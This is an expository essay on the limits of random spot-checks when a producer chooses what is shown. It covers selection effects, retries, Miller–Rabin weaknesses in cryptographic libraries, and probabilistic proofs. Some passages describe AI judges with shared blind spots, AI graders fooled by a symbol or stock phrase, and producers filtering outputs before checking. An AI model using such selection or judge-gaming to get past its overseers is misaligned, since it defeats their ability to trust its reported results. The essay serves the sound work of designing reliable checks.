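# Whether random spot-checks justify confidence when the producer chooses what is shown

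## What a random check shows and what it assumes

A spot-check tests a few items from a larger set, or a few points within one item. Auditors spot-check invoices, and factories spot-check parts. Computer scientists use the same idea to test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and a few dozen random trials leave a chance of error too small to matter. Spot-checks are attractive because they take little work. A small sample can rule out a high rate of faults with great confidence, and the sample size needed hardly depends on how large the whole set is.

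That confidence rests on an assumption about who controls the sample. In the textbook case, called independent sampling, the person who does the testing (the checker) draws at random from a set fixed before the draw. The person, company or AI system that made the items (the producer) can neither predict nor influence the draw. Many checks that people rely on don't meet these conditions. A drug company may decide which of its trials to publish, and an AI company may decide which of its model's proofs or benchmark scores outsiders see. Even a careful, random check may then cover only material that the producer picked. How much confidence is justified depends on what the checker wanted to know and which part of the sampling the producer controlled.

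### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose that a share p of all the checks a checker could make would reveal a fault. One random check then finds the fault with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them finds the fault is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5% of the items in a large batch are bad, 58 random draws will all come up clean 5.1% of the time, and 59 draws 4.8% of the time. A checker who sees 59 clean draws can therefore reject a bad rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Quality engineers call this the success run theorem. Jose (2023) gives it as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the share of good items, so 22 clean draws are enough for 90% confidence that at least 90% of items are good. In nuclear safety, *Evaluation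 of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes 59 simulation runs as a common way to bound the 95th percentile of a result with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

Medical reviewers use a shortcut for the same calculation, called the rule of three. If none of n patients had a given side effect, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that the drug causes none, and that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The formula also assumes that a check will recognise any fault it lands on.

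The "95%" means that a batch with 5% bad items would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular batch is good, which depends on how common bad batches are.

The exponent in the formula counts independent checks, and repeating a check does not always add an independent one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron language models for olympiad mathematics, describes a search that accepts a proof only if 16 AI judgments, eight from each of two versions of the model, all give it full marks. In an audit, two incorrect proofs got full marks from all 16, and from eight further judgments by a third version. If each judgment had an independent one-in-two chance of noticing an error, 24 in a row would miss it about once in 17 million tries. The judges shared a blind spot, so the repeated judgments were mostly not new checks.

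### Why faults must be widespread

Everything above depends on p not being tiny. In a proof of 1,000 steps, a single false step may make the conclusion as false as if every step were wrong. A checker who reads 30 steps at random has a 3% chance of finding the false one. To have a 95% chance, the checker would have to read 950 steps, which saves almost no work compared with reading the whole proof.

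Deliberate deception makes this worse, since a producer who wants a false claim to pass has reason to keep the faults few. Sudan's review *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* points out that one can write a "proof" of any assertion with a single, well-hidden error, as in the familiar proofs that 1 = 2. A random check can still give a guarantee, but it may be weak. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organizer who checks an AI-written schedule against one of its J requirements, chosen uniformly at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however the AI answers. That guarantee is useful with ten requirements, but with a thousand it falls to 0.1%, and a schedule that breaks only one requirement will almost always pass.

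One remedy is to change the format of the proof. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") shows that a producer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form in which errors cannot be confined to a few places. The original construction relies on error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of information over many places. A correct proof in this format always passes. If the claim is false, every attempted proof fails a fixed share of the possible checks, however long the argument. In one version that Sudan reports, the checker reads three bits and catches a false claim almost half the time, so ten independent repetitions would miss a false claim about once in a thousand times. The size of the rewritten proofs was an obstacle to practical use for many years, but later constructions made them much smaller.

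Ordinary proofs, computer programs and research reports do not come in this format. For most things people want to check, p is unknown, but for a few problems it is large even without the format. In the Miller–Rabin primality test, for example, one random trial exposes any odd composite number with probability at least 3/4, according to University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation*.

### Three questions that a check might answer

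A checker may want to know whether one particular output is right, what share of the outputs shown is right, or how often the producer is right across everything it made, including failures and discarded versions (the full record). People switch between these questions without noticing, even though selection by the producer makes some of the answers much less reliable than others.

A producer's choice of what to show does the least harm to a verdict on a single output, provided that the test has a known chance of exposing any false claim. Zhang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that limit the chance of accepting each false claim from guarantees about average error over a range of tasks. A limit that holds for each claim still holds when the producer chooses which claims to submit. The chance of accepting a false claim is called soundness error, and *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework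 for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof Generation by LLM Agents* (2026) defines it against a producer who uses the most deceptive strategy available. One group of its tasks for AI systems has a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million, so the producer's reasons for submitting a particular claim matter little there.

An average gives no such protection. If a test catches 95% of typical errors, a producer can look for the atypical ones.

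To estimate the share of correct answers among the outputs shown, a checker needs a random sample of those outputs and a reliable way to grade them. The estimate is valid even if the producer chose which outputs to show, but it applies only to those outputs, so it is a mistake to treat it as the producer's overall rate of correct answers.

Suppose a producer makes 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are right, and shows only those that pass a filter. The filter keeps 95% of the right outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 380 right and 30 wrong, so the producer shows 410 outputs and 93% of them are right. A checker who draws at random from the 410 will correctly arrive at about 93%. The draw says nothing about the 40%, because very different full records lead to the same figure:

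| Right outputs among 1,000 made | Share of right outputs kept | Share of wrong outputs kept | Outputs shown | Share right among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 5% | 410 | 93% |
| 927 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.8% | about 102 | 93% |
| 400 | 84% | 34% | about 537 | 62% |
| 400 | 61% | 2% | about 255 | 95% |

The last two rows use error rates for real AI checkers from *Checking the Checkers* (2026). A language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialized model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, in a test where the wrong answers were artificially corrupted. The producer in the example is right 40% of the time with either checker as the filter, but 62% of the shown outputs are right with the first and 95% with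 the second, so a spot-check of the shown outputs measures the producer and the filter together.

A checker who knows that the producer made 1,000 outputs, and knows the filter's two rates, can still recover the 40% by solving 0.95x + 0.05(1,000 − x) = 410, which gives x = 400. This calculation requires the size of the full record and the selection rule (how the producer picks what to show), which the checker can't learn by drawing more outputs from the 410.

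### How a producer can interfere

A producer can interfere with a random check in four ways, and they call for different precautions.

**Choosing the item after learning the checks.** If the producer of the 1,000-step proof knows which 30 steps the checker will read, they can put the false step elsewhere, and the chance of detection drops from 3% to zero. A producer can also defeat a random check without knowing the whole draw in advance. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a producer who submits numbers between 0 and 1 one at a time to a checker who keeps each with a fixed probability. After each submission, the producer learns whether the checker kept the number. The producer starts with 0.5. Whenever the checker keeps a number, all later numbers are higher, and whenever the checker passes one over, all later numbers are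 lower. Each new number is the midpoint of the remaining range. Every number kept is therefore lower than every number passed over. Although the checker kept each number at random, the final sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers submitted, which is about as unrepresentative as a sample can be.

Woodruff and Zhou stress that this can happen without anyone intending it, because inputs that merely react to earlier results can break the independence between the draw and the data. A producer may be able to fool an AI judge just by knowing its habits. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average rate of wrongly accepted answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, against 14.6% for GPT-4o. The basic precaution, which the PCP theorem also requires, is to fix the item before drawing the checks. A producer can prove it kept this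 order by publishing a commitment before the draw, a fingerprint of the record that would expose any later change.

A developer who picks the benchmark can pick an easy one, just as an exam candidate who picks the questions can pick easy ones. This can help or hurt an examiner who knows how many results there were and allows for the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares one random result with the best of several for such an examiner. If the noise in the results follows a normal distribution, the best result is more informative than a random one. Extreme luck is rare, so the best of many draws varies less and differences in ability stand out more clearly. With exponential noise, extreme luck is more common, and selection makes the result less informative.

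Selected evidence can be good evidence, but the favourable case requires the examiner to know a lot. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a receiver who cannot tell whether the sender left data out or how much data the sender had. In that setting, the sender does nearly as well as possible by claiming that things are somewhat better than they are and showing data that look just as honest data would if the claim were true. The receiver then learns less from the reported data, though high-quality evidence makes up part of the loss.

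**Retrying until a check passes.** The detection formula also gives a producer's chance of getting a bad output accepted by retrying. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs, a producer that cannot solve a problem has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted in 59 independent attempts. A checker who sees only that answer and its pass mark cannot tell it from a success at the first try, so the checker needs to know how many attempts were made. Across many problems, more attempts produce more accepted answers but do not make those answers more trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), a study based on coding tasks, concludes that any checker with a non-zero rate of false acceptances limits the accuracy that retrying can reach. Retrying weakens a test with an error rate of one in eight million far less than one with an error rate of one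 in twenty.

The producer may choose the set from which the draw is made, as in the case of the 410 outputs. The checker can then control the draw completely and still get a true answer about the wrong set. The American standard on audit sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection, and states that sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the ones left out. A larger sample from the sales ledger would not reveal unrecorded sales, for instance, so the auditor should sample shipping documents, where those sales would still leave a trace.

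Choosing what is shown can also hurt the producer, once the checker starts to wonder why this item was chosen. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who sees several possible policies and puts one forward. In its example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and x averages 1, so a policy picked at random benefits both sides on average. If the proposer always picks the policy with the highest x and the responder cannot judge the proposal, the average x proposed is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 with three policies to choose from. A fourth policy adds 1/4 and raises the average to 2.08, so the responder would lose on average by accepting and therefore refuses.

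Ali and colleagues then give the proposer eight policies and let the responder see a proposal's true value one time in four. The proposer now behaves well in about 84% of cases, yet a responder who cannot see the value approves only about 17% of the time. On average the proposer gets 0.58 and the responder 0.10. If the proposer let chance pick the policy instead, they would get 0.90 and 1.03 respectively.

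## Primality tests on numbers supplied by someone else

Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, often 1,024 or 2,048 binary digits (bits) long. A program usually makes its own by testing random odd numbers until one passes, but sometimes it receives them from outside. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over a public line, using a large prime and some related numbers. These numbers are public, so a server or a published standard can supply them. For example, the Telegram messenger's server sends them to users' devices (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018, *Prime and Prejudice*). If the supplied "prime" is secretly composite (a product of smaller numbers), whoever knows its factors may be able to split the hard problem that protects the secret into several easy ones.

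The producer may have chosen the number carefully. This gives them almost no advantage if the checker runs a random test properly, but many widely used programs did not run the test properly.

### The Miller–Rabin test

If n is prime, then for every base a from 1 to n − 1, the power a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. A simple test based on this result, Fermat's little theorem, is to pick a base, compute the power, and declare n composite if the remainder is not 1. But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, leave remainder 1 for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. When all the prime factors of a Carmichael number are very large, hardly any base reveals that it is composite, so random draws are very unlikely to find one that does.

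The Miller–Rabin test gets round this by also looking at the steps on the way to a^(n−1). For an odd number n, it runs as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This writes n − 1 as 2^e · d, with d odd.
2. Draw a base a at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Compute the remainder of a^d on division by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, the number passes this round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it again, up to e − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, the number passes.
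5. If it never turns up, n is certainly composite.

A remainder of n − 1 acts as −1 in multiplication, so the two ways to pass are a^d ≡ 1 (mod n), or a^(2^i · d) ≡ −1 (mod n) for some i from 0 to e − 1, where ≡ means "leaves the same remainder as".

Every prime passes with every base. In the sequence a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), ..., a^(n−1), each term is the square of the one before, and for a prime n the last term is 1. If the square of x is 1, then n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x is 1 or −1. Working backwards from the final 1, we therefore reach a −1 unless every term is 1. A composite number isn't guaranteed to pass, because other numbers can also square to 1 when n is composite.

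The number 91 = 7 × 13 is small enough to test by hand. Since n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, we have e = 1 and d = 45, and we only need to compute a^45. For base 2, 2^12 = 4,096 is one more than 45 × 91, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91. Therefore 2^45 leaves the same remainder as 2^9 = 512, which is 57. That is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite, and number theorists call base 2 a witness.

With base 10, however, 91 passes the test. Dividing 10^3 = 1,000 by 91 leaves 90, or −1, so 10^45 = (10^3)^15 leaves (−1)^15 = −1. Base 10 is one of 18 non-witnesses among the 90 possible bases: 1, 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53, 62, 69, 74, 75, 79, 81, 82 and 90. A random base therefore fails to show that 91 is composite with probability 18/90 = 1/5, and five random bases all fail with probability (1/5)^5, or one in 3,125.

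### Why the choice of number hardly helps

The Monier–Rabin bound limits how many non-witnesses a composite number can have. Write S(n) for the number of non-witnesses of an odd composite n, and φ(n) for how many of the numbers from 1 to n share no factor with n. Then, for every odd composite n except 9,

S(n) ≤ φ(n)/4.

Since φ(91) = 6 × 12 = 72, 91 reaches the upper bound of φ(n)/4 non-witnesses, which is 18. For any composite, φ(n) is less than n − 1, so fewer than a quarter of all bases are non-witnesses, except for 9, where the share is exactly a quarter (two of eight). Once n is fixed, each base is drawn independently, so a composite passes t rounds with probability at most 4^−t. Ten rounds bring this below one in a million, and 40 bring it to 2^−80, a common target in cryptography.

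The bound holds for every composite number. A producer who knows the test, the theorem and the factors of n, and who spends years searching for the worst n, can raise the error per round to about a quarter but no higher. The bound does require the checker to draw the bases at random after the producer has fixed n. A producer who learned in advance that the bases would be 10, 12 and 16 could submit 91, a composite number that passes the test with all three.

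When nobody is trying to deceive, the test does far better than the bound. The odd composites next to 91 are 93 and 95, and each has only two non-witnesses, 1 and n − 1. Every odd number passes with those two bases, so programs usually leave them out of the draw, and any other base exposes 93 or 95. The number of non-witnesses depends on the factors that d, the odd part of n − 1, shares with the odd part of p − 1 for each prime factor p of n. For 91, the odd parts of 7 − 1 and 13 − 1 are both 3, which divides 45, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 non-witnesses. For 95 = 5 × 19, the odd parts are 1 and 9, neither of which shares a factor with 47, so there are 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. Large random composites rarely have the kind of overlap that 91 has.

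This gives a much smaller average-case error. Suppose a program draws a random odd number of b bits and tests it with t random bases. The probability that a number which passes is nevertheless composite is less than

b^(3/2) · 2^t · t^(−1/2) · 4^(2 − √(tb)),

provided that b is at least 21 and t is between 3 and b/9. For 1,024 bits and three rounds this is below 2^−89. In the worst case, three rounds leave an error of up to 1/64.

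The worst-case figure is the chance that a given composite passes, while the average-case figure is the chance that a number which passed is composite. The average-case figure therefore depends on where the numbers come from. If an attacker sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the checker runs.

Bad composites are easy to make on purpose. If x is odd and 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime, their product n has φ(n) = 8x² and exactly 2x² non-witnesses, which meets the bound of φ(n)/4. The share of non-witnesses is a fifth for n = 91, where x = 3, and rises towards a quarter as x grows. Albrecht and colleagues put the chance that a random x works at roughly (2/ln x)². For a 2,048-bit n that is about one in 125,000, so an ordinary computer soon finds a suitable x. Only one other family reaches the bound, the Carmichael numbers with three prime factors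 that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4. For every other composite, the number of non-witnesses is at most φ(n)/6.

### How cryptographic libraries went wrong

Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in more than a dozen software libraries and tried to build composites that each would accept. They succeeded against many of the libraries, for three separate reasons.

OpenSSL, the most widely used of the libraries, chose its bases well but used too few. By default, it set the number of rounds from the average-case formula. Longer random numbers are less likely to be composites that often pass the test, so the number of rounds fell from 27 for numbers under 150 bits to two for those of 1,300 bits or more. This is sound when a program tests its own random numbers, but length gives no protection when somebody else chose the number. A 2,048-bit composite of the form (2x + 1)(4x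 + 1) passed with probability 1/16, although the documented error was below 2^−80. The researchers found no warning in the documentation about maliciously chosen numbers.

GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, let users run many rounds, but the bases were predictable. Each call started the random number generator from the same state, so testing the same n always produced the same bases. The documentation described 15 to 50 rounds as reasonable. A composite with the maximum share of non-witnesses would pass 15 truly random rounds about one time in a billion. With predictable bases, the producer could test composites in advance until one passed, then submit that one.

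A direct search would have taken about 2^47 attempts, partly because GMP also applied a Fermat test with base 210. The researchers shortened the search by restricting x to the form kM + 189, where M is the product of the first 69 primes and k is a random whole number. This kept small primes from dividing 2x + 1 or 4x + 1, which made it about 25 times more likely that both were prime. Choosing 189 also ensured that the Fermat test was always passed. After 33,885 core-hours, or about 39 hours on 872 processor cores, they had a 1,024-bit composite that passes GMP's 15 rounds every time, because GMP reuses the same bases. Each additional round multiplies the expected work by about four, so 20 rounds would have needed roughly 4,000 core-years instead of the 3.9 that the researchers used.

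Other libraries took their bases from a short list, so running more rounds did not help. JavaScript Big Number (JSBN) picked each base at random from the 168 primes below 1,000. At least three quarters of all possible bases expose a composite number, but a producer can build a composite that no base on the list exposes. François Arnault had already published a method for doing this. It turns each prime on the list into a condition on the remainders of the composite's prime factors, then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to combine these conditions into one. The researchers searched among the numbers that satisfied the combined condition and found a 4,279-bit composite that passes the test for every base on the list, so JSBN would accept it however many bases it drew at random.

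The same method produced composites that passed the tests in Cryptlib, which used at most the first 100 primes as bases, and LibTomMath, which used at most the first 256. The composites get longer as the list of bases does. For the 100 primes, 2,329 bits were enough, and the example for all 256 had 7,023 bits. Including composite bases gives little extra protection. Mini-GMP, a small version of GMP, used the values of x² + x + 41 for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on as bases, and 15 of the first 101 are composite. If n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, then e = 1, and a base a passes exactly when a^d is 1 or −1 modulo n. The product of two passing bases also passes, so a composite base passes whenever all its prime factors do.

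The table gives some of the results, with t for the number of rounds.

| Library | Choice of bases | Documented error | Best result with built composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | Random, two rounds for long numbers | Below 2^−80 | Pass with probability 1/16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | Same bases each time for the same n | 4^−t | Always pass, up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | Values of x² + x + 41 | 4^−t | Always pass, up to 101 rounds |
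| JSBN 1.4 | Random, from primes below 1,000 | Below 2^−t | Always pass |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | First t primes, up to 256 | 4^−t | Always pass |
| Botan 2.6.0 | Random, rounds depend on the caller's settings | None given | Pass with probability 4^−t |
| Java 10 | Random, plus a Lucas test | Below 2^−t | None found for numbers of 100 bits or more |

Botan's result is the Monier–Rabin bound. Its documentation distinguished random numbers from possibly hostile ones, and its test had a setting that let the caller specify which kind of number it was testing.

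A flawed primality test does not always lead to a successful attack. OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman code was safe from these attacks because it required "safe primes", for which p and (p − 1)/2 must both be prime, and the researchers could not construct composites that passed both tests. Bouncy Castle and Botan allowed a wider choice of parameters, and for those libraries the researchers constructed sets that could pass the checks yet left the underlying discrete logarithm problem easy to solve. Bouncy Castle's check on incoming parameters ran a single Miller–Rabin round, so a specially constructed composite had about a one-in-four chance of passing.

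Even a one-in-16 chance of passing is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a program quietly rejects a bad number and waits for another, 47 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who is caught may also have an innocent explanation. The data-transfer tool socat once shipped with a 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman "prime" that was composite. Its maintainers replaced the number and said they could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor, because there was no indication of how it was chosen.

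In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) replaced the primes supplied to nine smartcards from five large manufacturers with composites. Eight of the nine did not test these numbers for primality, so composites with no special construction fooled them. The researchers could then recover the cards' private keys. The code on cards already in use often can't be updated, and the platform gave developers no primality test to call themselves.

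### Repairs

The simplest fix is to use the worst-case bound to set the number of rounds for any number that comes from outside, and to draw unpredictable bases from the full range. Forty rounds give an error probability of at most 2^−80, and 64 give at most 2^−128. Libgcrypt's main checking function already ran 64 rounds, but a lower-level function in the same library could run as few as five, which only guarantees an error probability of at most 1/1,024.

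Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round, always with base 2, and a Lucas test. The Lucas test uses sequences in which each term depends on the previous two. In a simple case, these are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21. A prime p that ends in 3 or 7 divides the (p + 1)th Fibonacci number. For example, 7 divides the eighth, which is 21. So a number ending in 3 or 7 that fails this test is composite.

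Each half of the test accepts some composites that the other rejects. The composite 323 = 17 × 19 passes the Lucas half because it divides the 324th Fibonacci number, but it fails Miller–Rabin with base 2. The smallest composite that passes Miller–Rabin with base 2 is 2,047 = 23 × 89, which fails the Lucas half. Researchers know how to build large composites that pass one half or the other, but the two constructions differ so much that nobody has combined them.

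No known composite passes the standard Baillie–PSW test. This is a different kind of assurance from the 4^−t bound, because the test involves no random draw and no theorem limits its errors. An exhaustive search has ruled out exceptions below 2^64, including any chosen to fool the test. The evidence for larger numbers is weaker. Primo, a program that proves numbers prime, uses Baillie–PSW for intermediate steps, and a wrong answer there would have made the final proof fail. This has never happened, which led Primo's developer to estimate that there are no exceptions with fewer than about 10,000 digits. But the numbers Primo tests were not built to fool Baillie–PSW, so its record is closer to average-case evidence. The number theorist Carl Pomerance has argued informally that infinitely many exceptions exist. Against a hostile producer, the case for Baillie–PSW rests largely on experts' failure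 to construct one.

A checker can get both kinds of protection by adding random Miller–Rabin rounds to a Lucas test. The guarantee from the random rounds holds whether or not the conjecture about Baillie–PSW is true.

By the time Albrecht and colleagues published, Botan had responded by adding rounds and a Lucas test, and the developers of LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt planned to switch to Baillie–PSW. WolfSSL was moving to pseudorandom bases. Bouncy Castle chose to stop testing Diffie–Hellman parameters and accept only those on an approved list, so the producer can no longer supply its own. GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib had not changed, and OpenSSL's default remained weak against maliciously chosen numbers.

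Two of the same researchers then designed a test that doesn't let programmers choose the number of rounds. The test, presented in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (Massimo and Paterson, 2020), takes a number and returns only "composite" or "probably prime". Its answer is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^−128 for every input. On random odd 1,024-bit numbers it was 17% faster than OpenSSL's default test, so protection against hostile numbers did not have to slow down routine prime generation. OpenSSL's developers adopted the design in full for version 3.0.

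### Tests without a random draw

A deterministic test has no random draw for anyone to control. For small numbers, a fixed list of bases is enough, because mathematicians have checked every number in the range. Using the first 12 primes, from 2 to 37, as bases is enough to identify every composite below 2^64. No finite list works for all numbers, and the libraries that relied on fixed lists went wrong by using them far beyond any such limit.

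Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test (2002), the first primality test that is deterministic, rests on no unproved conjecture and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. It uses the fact that if a shares no factor with n, then n is prime exactly when the polynomials (X + a)^n and X^n + a have the same coefficients modulo n. Comparing every coefficient would take far too long, so the test compares shortened versions for a limited number of values of a, and these comparisons are provably enough. The test is still too slow for everyday use. The checker can instead ask the producer for a primality certificate, a short proof that is much faster to verify than to find.

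Miller's original test of 1976 predates the random version. It tries every base from 2 up to a limit, which later work by Eric Bach set at 2(ln n)². The non-witnesses of a composite n that share no factor with it all lie in a set that is closed under multiplication and leaves out some of the numbers sharing no factor with n. If every base up to the limit were a non-witness, their products would also lie in that set. But those products include every number that shares no factor with n, so at least one base up to the limit must be a witness.

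The claim about products depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as the ordinary one is not enough. The ordinary hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The generalised version says the same of the related Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among different remainders. Miller's test relies on it only for the L-functions attached to quadratic characters, which track whether a number is a square modulo another.

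In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, including a proof that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the result makes some algorithms deterministic, with a link to Miller–Rabin, but has no practical effect because the random versions are already fast.

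The October result did not justify Miller's test with the limit 2(ln n)². *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups and small generators* (Frei, Sofos and Widmer, 2026) calculates how far one must search for primes of a given type if there are no zeros beyond a certain line. With the line at 7/8, the limit for the quadratic characters grows like (ln n)⁸ times a smaller logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. For a 2,048-bit number, (ln n)⁸ alone is about 10^25. This limit is enough for a deterministic polynomial-time test, which AKS had already provided, but it does not give programmers a usable stopping point.

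The November result does justify Miller's limit of 2(ln n)², which no longer depends on a conjecture. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, developed with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library then certified the classical hypothesis in a joint statement. Miller's test needs the generalised form, which appears in a separate record of checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that this record confirms the five main theorems and covers the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider classes of L-functions to which mathematicians also extend the hypothesis. Miller's test does not need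 those wider classes.

For a 2,048-bit number, ln n is about 1,420 and the limit is about 4 million, so a checker who wants certainty must run about that many rounds on a number that passes. A checker who uses 64 random bases instead accepts an error probability of at most 2^−128 and does about 1/63,000 of the work.

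## Relying on random trials that another person reports

A reader who finds 64 Miller–Rabin bases in a published paper has only the author's word that they were chosen at random, whereas someone who runs the test knows how they were chosen. The reader can confirm that none of the listed bases proves the number composite, but a composite number may have many such bases, and the list doesn't show whether the author picked them deliberately. Philosophers of mathematics have argued since the 1990s about whether this matters to what should count as a proof. Their dispute also bears on how far to believe anyone who reports a random check.

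### The dispute over probabilistic proofs

Mathematicians don't accept passing many rounds of the Miller–Rabin test as proof that a number is prime. Philosophers call such a result a probabilistic proof, meaning that a false claim would pass the test only with a known, small probability. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) looked for an epistemic reason to exclude these proofs, one related to finding the truth, and found no satisfying one.

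The wish to avoid errors doesn't explain why mathematicians count trial division, but not the random Miller–Rabin test, as a proof that a number is prime. Fallis compares the two methods. Trial division divides n by every number up to its square root. It is deductive, so the answer is certain if nobody makes a mistake. But for a large n it takes far more calculations than Miller–Rabin, and any of them could go wrong, so the random test can be more reliable. Errors in deductive proofs can also be hard to find. Alfred Kempe's "proof" of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the mistake, whereas someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can draw more bases. A wish for understanding doesn't explain the distinction either, because trial division gives no more insight into why a number is prime. Fallis, in *more on probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list, was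 inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results confirmed by tests like Miller–Rabin.

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) grants all this and proposes a reason Fallis had not considered. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps on the page, without trusting the author. Very long proofs and proofs with routine gaps qualify, because experts can check the steps and fill the gaps. Computer proofs are a borderline case because readers can inspect the program and run it again but still rely on a machine.

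A list of Miller–Rabin bases doesn't by itself justify confidence that a number is prime, because the reader has to trust that the author didn't choose the bases to suit the number or the number to suit the bases. An author who wants 91 to pass as prime can list the bases 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17, and every calculation will be correct even though 91 is 7 × 13.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, answers that readers needn't believe anything about the author's bases, because they can draw their own. For example, a paper can state that 2^6,972,593 − 1, a number with about 2.1 million digits, is prime and invite readers to run Miller–Rabin for as many rounds as they find convincing. A statement about which bases the author used is a historical claim, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma in a different way. Jackson thinks it absurd to demand that readers verify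 such a claim just by reading the paper.

Easwaran anticipated this argument. Readers who draw new bases go through different steps from the author's, so they do not receive the same proof. They receive evidence instead, much as when one laboratory repeats another's experiment. Jackson objects that ordinary proofs fail the same standard. To check a paper's claim that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader cross-multiplies and another compares decimals, and nobody minds that their steps differ. A definition that lets readers fill a gap by deduction but not by random trials assumes the superiority of deduction that it was meant to explain.

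Jackson seems right that anyone with the number and enough computing time can become as confident as they like by running their own trials. But this reply makes no use of the author's list, so it doesn't answer Easwaran's point about the reported trials, which is the one that matters to a reader who can't run new ones.

Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, a reply first printed in 2011, concedes that the earlier work considered only the goals of individual mathematicians. Transferability benefits the community because it lets mathematicians check one another's work without relying on testimony. Fallis still denies that this explains mathematicians' complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. Easwaran noted that the experimental sciences do well with results that are reproducible but not transferable, and left open whether mathematicians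 should follow them.

D'Alessandro (2023) refines this idea in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, pointing out that mathematicians often accept proofs with real mistakes, which no reader could rightly find convincing as written. Groups who worked through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture found gaps and errors, but could repair them with Perelman's own methods. D'Alessandro therefore doesn't require an accepted proof to be correct as written, but still requires that any competent reader can check each step. A random draw made on the author's computer fails this second requirement.

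Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* raises an objection that would apply even if the reader had watched the draw. If forty clean rounds were enough to know that n is prime, one could deduce that no untried base is a witness, because a prime has none. This is like drawing forty white balls from an urn whose balls are either all white or more than three quarters black, and then claiming to know that the next ball won't be black. Most epistemologists deny that a ticket holder can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. Hamami concludes that the rounds give knowledge only that n is very probably prime. This conclusion is about the word "know" and doesn't lower the probability, so it gives a checker no reason to rely on the number any less.

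### What a reported list is worth

Bayes' rule puts a figure on Easwaran's worry. In its odds form, it says that

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | n is prime) / P(report | n is composite).

The fraction on the right is the evidence ratio. It measures how strongly the report should move a reader, whatever the reader believed beforehand.

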